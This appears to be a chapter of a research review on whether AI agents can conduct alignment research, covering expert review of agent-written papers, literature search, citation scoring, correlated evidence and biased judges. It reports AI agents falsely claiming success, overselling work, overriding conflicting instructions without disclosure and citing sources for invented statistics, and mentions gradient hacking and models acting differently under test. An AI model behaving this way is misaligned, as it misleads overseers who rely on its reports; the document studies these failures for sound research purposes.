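For a few questions, people with unusual expertise can grade an agent's judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked some of that paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The reviewers had spent months on the question, and the agents couldn't look up the answer.

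The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, along with $3,000 in model usage, separate computing credit for experiments, and web access.

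The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

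Most of the problems were in how the agents handled their early results. They tested reasonable hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the hypotheses when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and dropped them all. It then argued that no suitable detector could exist, with more than 100 hours left before the deadline. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The task required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have encouraged the claim.

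More feedback didn't solve this. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The reviewer identified many of the faults that the experts later considered most serious, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents gave the complaints similar weight and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could provide a training signal. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

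The agents were more honest than many of the team had expected. They gave up attractive claims when the experiments didn't support them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. The team also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a real-world dataset of the right kind, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

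This is early evidence from two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. They plan further runs with newer models. Opus 4.8 is a general model, so the study doesn't show that training on findable answers caused its mistakes. But it does count against a strong version of Amodei's claim, at least for models of mid-2026, because whatever generalised to the engineering and the literature review did not generalise to deciding which evidence was enough.

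OpenAI made a similar distinction when it announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the company's agents produced, but this is weak evidence about their planning ability, because a decision takes few words and researchers choose what to delegate.

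OpenAI also reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. These figures cover only tasks whose outcome could be established, so they leave out uncertain cases much as the training questions do.

### Testing whether judgment transfers

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of test task that resemble hard-to-supervise work but have known answers.

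The first kind uses research projects finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project, ask it to continue, and compare its work with what people did. They could also train copies of a model on different proxies and see which copy does best. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there are more finished projects to test them on, but they are also weaker. To test the effect of findable answers, researchers could give a model the same project before and after retrieval-verified training.

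A search agent could look up how a published project ended, so testers would have to restrict it to older documents or use unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Finished projects are also more likely to have reached a clear result. A test built from them could therefore include too few cases in which the right decision was to stop or to report that the evidence was inconclusive.

Experts can grade the other kind of task, but non-experts can't. Bowkis and colleagues mainly want to use these tasks to find out which methods of supervision help non-experts judge well, but the tasks could also test training proxies. For example, people with no statistical training could rate an agent's interpretations of conflicting medical studies, and developers could train one copy of a model on those ratings and another on questions with findable answers. Statisticians would then grade both copies'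 interpretations. The non-experts stand in for alignment researchers supervising work they can't fully evaluate. The comparison is imperfect because the statisticians can correct the non-experts' mistakes, while alignment researchers may have nobody to correct the mistakes they all share.

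## Can these agents find and use the alignment literature?

Training on questions with findable answers should improve an agent's ability to find relevant work more than any other research skill. The experts who rejected the agents' NeurIPS papers were impressed by the papers' literature reviews. But alignment researchers publish much of their work outside journals and conferences, and an agent can read that work only if its tools return it.

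A gap in the literature search can affect a whole project. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four "librarian" agents survey earlier methods. Five other agents, called automated alignment researchers, then propose, run and report alignment experiments in parallel for up to 48 hours. All five read the same survey, so if the librarians miss a method, all five start without it.

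### Where alignment researchers publish

Much alignment research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, usually on the repository arXiv. AI companies put other results on their own blogs and in system cards, which report how a new model performed in tests. Researchers also post on LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI section, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research.

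In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the field's output, including 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites, and 707 arXiv papers, among other sources. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A forum post can be much shorter than a paper, so these counts are a poor measure of how much research each source held. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*.

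Those figures are four years old, and machine-learning conferences now accept many more safety papers. But people who survey the field still search the forums. For its annual guide, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research went through all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts on AI. The guide's *Methodology* page lists its other sources, which include arXiv papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, several newsletters and a year of Twitter. The team collected about 3,300 candidate links and included roughly 800, compared with about 300 in the previous year's review. It mostly left out private documents and chat servers, where some research also circulates.

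For example, the 35 works that Bowkis and colleagues cite in their paper on automating alignment research are a mix of these sources.

| Kind of source | References | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints | 11 | AI debate, weak models supervising strong ones |
| Organisations' blog posts | 6 | Models that cheat on tests, automated researchers |
| LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts | 5 | Correlated evidence, models that influence their own training |
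| Personal essays | 4 | Crisp and fuzzy tasks, plans for automating alignment |
| Journal articles | 4 | Overreliance on automated advice, replication in psychology |
| System cards | 3 | How often models cheat or lie about impossible tasks |
| Podcast interview | 1 | Whether broad training generalises |
| Research memorandum | 1 | A method for combining expert opinions |

All four journal articles are about medicine, psychology or the reliability of science, so an agent limited to journals would find none of the alignment research in this list. An agent limited to arXiv could find 11 of the 35 works. It would miss Leike's essay on crisp and fuzzy tasks and the two Alignment Forum posts that Bowkis and colleagues credit with discussing correlated uncertainty earlier. This list comes from only one paper, which is largely conceptual, and a paper reporting experiments would probably cite more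 preprints and conference papers.

An agent answering the invented question about admitting uncertainty would also need informal sources. Redwood Research argues in a blog post that models oversell their work on long tasks, and the figure for how often GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success comes from a system card.

### Where a search can lose informal work

Some search tools cover only formal papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better. Its search agent writes its own queries but takes results only from arXiv. This suited the task because the ideas came from conference papers. On a conceptual alignment question, the same agent could miss most of the relevant work.

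DR Tulu, the agent trained with evolving rubrics, searches more widely. It chooses between Google and a search of papers in Semantic Scholar, an academic database. On ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of scientific literature questions, it used the paper search 90% of the time. On DeepResearchBench, whose questions are more general, it searched or browsed the web about 55% of the time.

Shao and colleagues present this as a strength because the agent adapts its tools to the question, but it could be a weakness for alignment. Many alignment questions read like questions about scientific literature, and an agent that treats them that way will rarely reach blogs or forums, even though its Google search could find them. This is a guess based on the agent's behaviour in other subjects. The agent is also limited to ten tool calls per report, which leaves little room to look elsewhere once the paper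 search has returned something plausible.

Even if a search engine lists a post, the agent may be unable to open it. Websites can publish rules about which pages automated programs may visit. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that follows these rules and does not go past paywalls or logins. Avoiding paywalls mainly excludes journal articles, since preprints and most forum posts are free to read. A forum's owners could also use crawling rules to block automated programs from the entire site.

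The *VeriTrace* agent also scores the quality of its sources. A score based on the text could help a careful forum post. A score based on the site's reputation, or a filter that accepts only sources from a list of credible domains, could exclude the post before the agent reads it.

Rewards can teach an agent to avoid informal work. If a rubric requires peer-reviewed evidence, a report that relies on a forum post loses marks however relevant the post is, and training makes the agent less likely to write such reports. In their test on rare genetic diseases, Shao and colleagues check whether a report contains the type of evidence specified in the question. This criterion makes sense in medicine, where doctors broadly agree that some types of study are stronger than others. Alignment researchers have no comparable ranking, so a developer who copied the criterion would have to invent one.

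A rubric can also disadvantage forum posts without mentioning them. If the search behind DR Tulu's initial criteria returns only papers, an agent that finds an important post earns no extra credit unless the rubric generator later adds a criterion for it. DeepRubric takes its evidence from Wikipedia and scientific papers, so its factual criteria can't depend on anything found only in a forum post.

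Finally, the model may favour familiar work among its search results. Much-cited papers appear often in training data, which could make them seem more trustworthy than an obscure post. Wen and colleagues tested for a related bias by adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of ideas that had performed worse. Their system's accuracy did not drop notably. But they had trained it on which ideas performed better, so a famous name helped it judge ideas only if the name predicted results. An agent trained to satisfy a language-model judge might behave differently.

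The amount of each paper the model received made a larger difference. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without search, 38.8% with abstracts from its search results, and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Wen and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas, so scores can fall below 50%. With abstracts alone, the model tended to favour older ideas. Forum posts often have no abstract, so an agent that judges them from a search extract has even less information.

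### What audits of research agents measure

An agent can cite every source accurately and still give a misleading picture of the evidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this by fixing a pool of N documents for each question. Each document has a score Y between −1 and 1, showing which side of a claim it supports and how strongly. The target is the average over the whole pool:

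θ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) ÷ N

An agent reads only some of the documents, so the average of what it reads can differ from θ. Xiao and colleagues had two language models search for evidence on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, in pools totaling 3,169 studies. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones, in the same pools, shifted the average of what the models read by about 0.24.

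Their correction first predicts the score of every document, including those the agent never opened. It then compares the predictions with the actual scores of the documents the agent read, giving more weight to discrepancies for documents the agent had been unlikely to choose. The correction reduced the shift to about 0.15. In a public research agent tested on other questions, it reduced the shift by 87%.

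The correction can't recover evidence that the agent had no chance of reading. Suppose that a share ρ of the pool is out of reach and the remaining documents average θ₊. The average for the whole pool could then be anywhere between

(1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ  and  (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ

An agent limited to arXiv could not reach 24 of the 35 works that Bowkis and colleagues cite, so ρ is about 0.69. If all 35 were evidence on a single claim (they are not) and the 11 preprints averaged +0.5, the overall average could be anything from −0.53 to +0.84, depending on the other 24. The agent could not tell which side the evidence favoured.

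Other audits look at the citations in finished reports. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) examined surveys of language-processing research by Google's and OpenAI's deep-research tools. Both tools tended to link to social media such as Facebook and Reddit, which the study treats as a source of error, and both were below average at identifying the more valuable research. The study covers only a few reports, and the companies update these tools often. Still, it suggests that commercial agents use some informal sources, and that their problem may be telling good ones from bad.

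*DeepTRACE* (2025) tests whether the sources an agent lists support its statements. In GPT-5's deep-research mode, 12.5% of statements lacked support, and only 40.3% of Gemini's citations were accurate. These measures do not distinguish between forum posts and journal articles.

None of these three audits measures how often agents find or cite posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so the risk that agents overlook such posts is plausible but not established. In a related case, the 2025 field review used a language model to filter its links for relevance and sort them by topic. This process produced systematic omissions, and the team ended up checking the links by hand after applying a more cautious filter. The review does not report whether forum posts were omitted more often than papers.

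### The case for preferring reviewed work

Peer reviewers catch errors, so an agent that can't judge an argument for itself has some reason to rely on their judgment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, covers only peer-reviewed research to ensure quality and rigour. It acknowledges that this leaves out preprints, where safety research often appears first, and forums central to discussion in some communities.

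The 2025 field review shows how errors can enter informal work. A reader whose team's research it covers reported that three entries had correct links but titles that matched no real papers or posts. The reader also found a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder link, and suspected that a language model had produced these entries. The review team says that people wrote the whole review and used language models only for specific tasks. The reader's comment appears beneath the post, so an agent can see the correction if it opens the full page but might repeat the invented titles if it works from a search extract.

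Formal papers have weaknesses too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a pilot study of ten alignment papers, found independent verification in none of them. Only one person coded each paper, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 27.8%, but the practice is probably uncommon.

Some facts have no reviewed source for an agent to prefer. The 29% figure for GPT-5.5, for example, comes from OpenAI's system card for its own model, which gives readers a reason for caution. But the figure is directly relevant to the invented question about admitting uncertainty, so a good report would include it and state its source.

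### Rewarding a post for its content

To train an agent to use informal work well, developers would first need questions whose answers draw on that work. They could get these by applying DeepRubric's method to a collection that includes forum posts, system cards and preprints. An agent that searched only for papers would then lose marks. The criteria should describe the finding or argument a report needs, not the type of source, so that an agent that finds the same point in a journal earns the same mark.

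The judge would also need to assess the relevant passage without seeing the author's name, the website, or the number of votes and citations. Developers could test whether the source label affects the reward by giving the judge the same text twice, once labelled as a conference paper and once as a forum post, and comparing the marks.

Hiding the source also hides its reputation, which is some evidence of reliability. The judge would need other evidence instead, such as the data and code behind an experiment, attempts to repeat it, and comments that point out mistakes. It could use these to check whether a post reports a measurement correctly.

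Many influential posts report no measurements. One LessWrong post that Bowkis and colleagues cite introduced the term "gradient hacking" for the possibility that a model could deliberately influence its own training. A judge can check whether an agent's report describes that idea accurately, but someone has to decide whether the post's argument is right before the agent can be rewarded for evaluating it well.

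## Does a well-supported report contain a sound argument?

Developers can already automate much of the checking that a report describes its sources accurately. Most use two measures. Citation recall is the share of a report's claims that are supported by their cited sources, and citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim beside them. Suppose a report makes ten factual claims and gives six of them one citation each, and five of those citations support their claims. Its recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and its precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

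A report that scores high on both measures is well supported by its sources, but its argument may still be unsound. Training that rewards high scores could therefore improve an agent's citations without improving its reasoning.

### How a judge checks each sentence

DeepRubric (Zhu et al.) includes such a check in its training reward. Software splits the report into claims and pairs each one with its citations. A language-model judge then compares each claim with the cited passages and scores recall as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It scores precision as 1 if the passages contain some key point of the claim and 0 if they are irrelevant.

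If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A factual claim that lacks a citation gets a recall score of 0, while a transition, summary or reasoning step gets 1. Uncited claims always get 1 for precision. The score for each claim is

2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

A claim with relevant but only partial support therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The average score over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The rest depends on having valid citation labels, at least six different citations and an even spread of citations through the text.

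The rule for uncited sentences is a problem for research. Suppose a report on the invented question about admitting uncertainty ends with "The habit should therefore survive in long tasks." This sentence gets full marks if the judge treats it as a reasoning step and 0 if the judge treats it as a factual claim. The judge doesn't check whether the conclusion follows in either case, so a good inference and a bad one get the same mark. The risk of a 0 also gives the agent a reason to avoid conclusions that no document already contains.

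The judges make mistakes even at the narrower task of checking whether a source supports a statement. On 100 such checks, *DeepTRACE* found a correlation of 0.62 between its judge and human annotators. That is enough to compare systems roughly, but a single verdict could easily be wrong.

### How well current agents cite

ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of scientific literature questions, measures both recall and precision. Zhu and colleagues give these percentages:

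| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DeepRubric before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

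Reinforcement learning clearly can teach an agent to cite better. The comparison with the commercial systems is less fair because, as Shao and colleagues point out, DR Tulu cites specific passages while those systems typically give only a link. Both open agents also had a citation reward for at least part of their training.

Citation scores vary widely between benchmarks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearchBench ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

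*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, so a reader who finds a relevant page behind a link has learned little about whether the claim is accurate.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures might be claims that the agent never meant to attribute to that source. Even so, the decline is a reason to doubt that a longer search will produce a more reliable survey.

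*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where errors enter the reports of three open systems. In these systems, some agents summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. The rate was 62.0% in AI-Q, where each summary covered all the documents that a search returned. The systems ran different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that agents lose track of the evidence when they combine sources, as they would have to in alignment research.

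An overall quality score can miss these failures. TrajectoryKit often cited a source for a statistic it had invented, yet its reports received quality scores close to MS-Agent's. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions, while the quality score stayed at 52.6. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

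### How a perfectly cited report can be wrong

A report can score 100% on both measures and still reach a false conclusion, for example because its source is mistaken. Suppose a study of the invented question counted every answer containing "I'm not sure" as an admission of uncertainty, even if the model then confidently stated a guess. A report that accurately describes the study's result would repeat the error and still score 100%.

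A report may also leave out contrary work. In the invented case of three studies, a report that cites only the two that found carry-over still has perfect citations. Such omissions seem to be common. *DeepTRACE* put debate questions to commercial systems and counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against, which is a lenient test. GPT-5's deep-research mode still gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Copilot's to 94.8%. The questions were worded in favour of one side, which may have influenced the answers, and the systems date from 2025.

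A report can also describe its evidence correctly but draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. A judge should notice if a report claims that a study of trivia questions tested programming tasks. It is less likely to object if the report describes the study correctly and then, in a separate sentence, recommends the same training for programming agents. That recommendation applies the result outside the setting that was studied, but no cited sentence contains the error. Sometimes no source could be found for the final inference, and this will be common for open alignment questions.

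Shao and colleagues tested agents on 47 questions about rare genetic diseases. They scored support (whether the cited sources backed the report's claims) separately from correctness (whether the report contained the facts that experts had listed). DR Tulu was competitive with the GPT-5 and Gemini systems on support but recovered fewer of the experts' facts.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

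The hardest error to spot may be one that all the sources share. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe. The model passes each test with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.4 if it is not, and it passes all ten. One pass favours safety by 2 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.4). If the studies are independent, ten passes favour it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw. Perhaps they all assume that a model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested. If that is false, each study passes with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. The ratio becomes

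0.8¹⁰ ÷ (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.107 ÷ 0.0108 ≈ 10

For someone who began with even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9% rather than 0.1%. More generally, if ε is the probability of the shared flaw and n studies all pass, the ratio is

1 ÷ (ε + (1 − ε) ÷ 2ⁿ)

As n grows, this approaches 1 ÷ ε. The table shows how quickly it gets there.

| Studies that all pass | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
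|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 10.0 |

If there is a 10% chance of a flaw, ten more studies of the same kind add almost nothing. Research that cut that chance to 5% would nearly double the ratio, from 10 to about 20. But a citation reward would favour a report that accurately described all twenty studies over one that described ten and questioned their shared assumption, because the question would have no source to cite.

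Bowkis and colleagues consider adding up such evidence central to alignment research, and they identify three sources of correlation. The AI agents that produce the research may share weights, training data and biases from the same reward model. Human reviewers may share blind spots. Different pieces of research may also rely on the same methods and concepts.

Some correlations are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for inspecting a model's internals. Others can exist among a group of papers even though no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose we toss two fair coins and record whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but any two determine the third. Checking papers in pairs would miss dependencies of this kind.

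The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ignored this possibility could fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues note that if a safety team tried to avoid the problem by having an agent choose a few key papers, the team would have to trust the agent's choice. They also doubt that existing methods for splitting a hard judgment into easier ones would help. AI debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. A person could judge every part correctly and still make the mistake of combining them as if they were independent.

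### What models do when sources conflict

Conflicting results are often the only visible sign of a mistaken source or a flawed assumption, so an agent that overlooks them loses its best chance to notice the problem. In the experiments with planted echoes, search agents often adopted a repeated false claim. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a similar result from DeepHalluBench, where agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly.

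*DRNOISE* tests the more basic habit of checking an answer against the records. It leaves the accurate records and the search tools unchanged, and adds one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer. Agents could still find the right answer by examining the records, but they did not do so consistently. For alignment research, this suggests that an agent might accept a paper's summary even when the data in the appendix contradict it.

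Models may not mention a conflict even when it is directly in front of them. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave tool-using agents contradictory instructions, some from stored memory and some from files describing how to do a task. The agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in the other 89.0%. Most of these agents answered with a bare tool call, which leaves no room for an explanation, so the 89.0% probably overstates how often a report would omit a conflict. But in 70% of the 506 runs that produced some text, the agent named neither the contradiction nor the instruction it had overridden.

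In that study, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, noted an exception in 31 of 79 runs with text. When the researchers added an instruction for resolving conflicts, this fell to 11 of 53. The instruction made agents comply more often and reveal less about what they had overridden. Training that rewards reaching a clear conclusion might have a similar effect.

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes a test closer to real research. It uses 11 tasks in which agents review company documents and report warning signs. The test changes a recurring number in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts. A successful report must flag the discrepancy, state that someone needs to reconcile the figures, and describe the difference accurately. This is a better standard than choosing the right number, since the documents may not show which is right.

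Conflicts between alignment papers are rarely this clear. Two studies can report different results because they used different models or defined honesty differently, in which case both may be correct. An agent would have to work out whether the studies actually conflict.

### Whether models can find flaws in an argument

An argument can be flawed even when its sources don't contradict each other, so someone has to examine the reasoning itself. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tried to automate this by having a judge check research reports from ten agents against ten rules about errors in facts, evidence and reasoning. The judge flagged 11,956 violations at a low-effort setting and 6,719 at a high-effort setting. The totals alone do not show which setting was more accurate.

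A difference in strictness would not matter much for training, because GRPO compares attempts only with other attempts at the same question. But the two settings also ranked the agents differently by how often they broke the rules. For the typical rule, the rank correlation between the settings was 0.48, which means about three quarters of the pairs of agents were in the same order in both (ignoring ties). For one rule, it was −0.04, no better than chance. These rankings average over many questions, while a training reward has to rank eight attempts at a single question, which is probably harder.

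The AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment found serious faults, but listed them among minor ones, where they were easy to miss. A reward that counts flaws would also give serious faults too little weight, because one bad inference can ruin a report with no other errors.

### Rewards that might narrow the gap

Counter-evidence is probably the easiest part of an argument to reward. A rubric for the invented question could require the report to discuss the study that found no carry-over, if the rubric's writer knows about that study. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a more general check. A judge decides whether the sources an agent retrieved conflict on the main claim, and marks the conflict as missed if the answer blends them into one unqualified conclusion.

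An agent can pass that check by never looking for contrary work, because it then has no conflict to report. Used alone as a reward, the check could teach the agent to search one-sidedly. A developer could prevent this by having a separate agent search for contrary evidence, or by planting conflicts in the documents, as in the company-review test. The training set would also need documents without conflicts. Otherwise the agent might learn to report a disagreement every time, much as models trained on unanswerable questions learned to refuse nearly everything.

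Scoring each inference step separately is harder. In the genetic-disease test, Shao and colleagues scored synthesis separately, but the score recorded only whether the report included a statement relating several sources. DeepRubric's logical criteria are more specific but come without evidence.

To trace citation errors, Hirsch and colleagues had a model collect the passages in the agent's inputs that supported each sentence, and a judge test whether those passages fully supported it. A developer could apply this method to a report's conclusion, with the earlier findings as inputs. But the method counts anything that the inputs do not fully support as a hallucination. That standard is reasonable for a summary, but a research conclusion usually goes beyond its evidence, so the test would reject good and bad conclusions alike. If the judge instead assessed whether the evidence made the conclusion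 likely, it would have to make the kind of judgment on which the two *RubricAtlas* settings disagreed.

A developer could also reward agents for stating what a claim depends on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and disclose contradictions. If the links also covered assumptions, a program could count how many of the ten safety studies relied on the same assumption. Some finance benchmarks already score how explicitly a report states and justifies its assumptions, according to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*.

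An agent could satisfy such a reward with a standard list of caveats, which is roughly how the agents in the NeurIPS experiment responded to criticism. It would be more useful to make the agent state how likely each assumption is to be false and what would follow if it were false. A program could then check the arithmetic. In the ten-study example, a report contradicts itself if it gives the shared flaw a 10% chance and still claims odds of 1,000 to 1.

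The program could not determine whether 10% was the right figure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes to see whether the agents can combine such evidence correctly. An agent that did well would have learned to handle dependencies in that data, but it might still miss an assumption that alignment researchers share and have never written down.

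## What do language-model judges favour when experts disagree?

A developer can test a language-model judge by counting its mistakes on questions with known answers. When experts disagree, there is no agreed answer to check against, so a judge that keeps preferring reports on one side of a dispute may be either biased or correct.

Researchers can still test the judge without knowing which side of the dispute is correct. They can show it the same report twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the author's university. If the score changes by more than it would when the judge rescores an unchanged report, the judge is responding to the university.

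### Changing one feature at a time

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judges for twelve biases. In most of the tests, a judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the team had altered one feature. The robustness rate is the share of choices that stayed the same. A judge's choice can change even when nothing has been altered, so the team also repeated the unaltered comparison and called the share of unchanged choices the consistency rate. The gap between the two rates roughly measures the feature's effect.

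| Feature changed | Choices that stayed the same | With nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 56.6–83.2% | 85.6–92.5% |
| Length of one answer | 88.4–97.7% | 97.0–99.9% |
| An invented citation added to one answer | 66.2–86.5% | 85.6–92.5% |
| A statement that most people prefer one answer | 61.0–79.1% | 85.6–92.5% |

The ranges cover all six judges, which differed considerably. The invented citation barely affected GPT-4-Turbo, which kept 84.6% of its choices, against 85.6% when nothing was changed. It affected ChatGPT much more, which kept 66.2%, against 90.6%. Claude 3.5 was the least affected by most of the changes, but when told of a majority opinion it kept only 61.0% of its choices, down from 91.5%. Some judges favoured longer answers and others favoured shorter ones. All six models are now old, so the method will stay useful for longer than the figures.

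The order of the answers had a larger effect when there were more to choose from. With three or four answers, most judges kept their choice less than half the time when the order changed. A rubric judge that marks each report separately avoids this problem. But the model that writes DR Tulu's evolving criteria reads all eight attempts together, so their order could influence which differences it turns into criteria.

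Calling any of these effects a bias assumes that the feature carries no information. Order clearly carries none, but majority opinion may carry some. If nine in ten alignment researchers reject a claim, a judge that can't assess the claim has some reason to lower its score. How much to lower it depends on whether those researchers reached their views independently. The tester has to decide how large a change is justified before calling it an error.

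### Authors and institutions

Researchers can test whether a model defers to status by having it review the same paper under different names. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten published articles under 40 invented names, each paired with Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities, and repeated each combination 50 times. A little-known university lowered the quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Such an affiliation also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, though the statistical evidence for the increase is weak.

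*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) tested nine models on 252 conference submissions and found that all nine tended to favour highly ranked institutions. The scores usually tied, but for accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the higher-ranked institution the better score in 15.3% of comparisons and the worse score in 6.2%. A long publication record had a larger effect. Several models gave more than 40% of accepted papers a higher score when the author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none.

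The team also calculated a "soft" rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r), for ratings r from 1 to 10

On this measure, one small model, Ministral 8B, favoured the higher-ranked institution in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%, although its stated ratings differed in under 6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe this as a hidden bias that later training may have masked. But they rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of just 0.01 counts as favouring an institution. The result is therefore only weak evidence of the preference's size, though it is good evidence of its direction.

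Other results vary by model. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), versions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA gave economics papers higher ratings with prominent authors' names than with no name, but Claude did not. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of author affiliation in two open models on 165 conference submissions. Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 to papers with no author details, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. But both models gave nearly every group of papers an average between 7 and 8, which left little room for any feature to change the scores.

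Judges may also give lower ratings when told that an AI did the work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) attached different statements about AI use to identical papers. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI research agent. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings.

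A judge's preference about the author would mostly cancel out during training, because the algorithm compares only attempts by the same agent. But those attempts cite sources from different institutions, so a judge that defers to prestige could still reward one attempt for citing a famous laboratory and mark down another for citing an unknown blogger.

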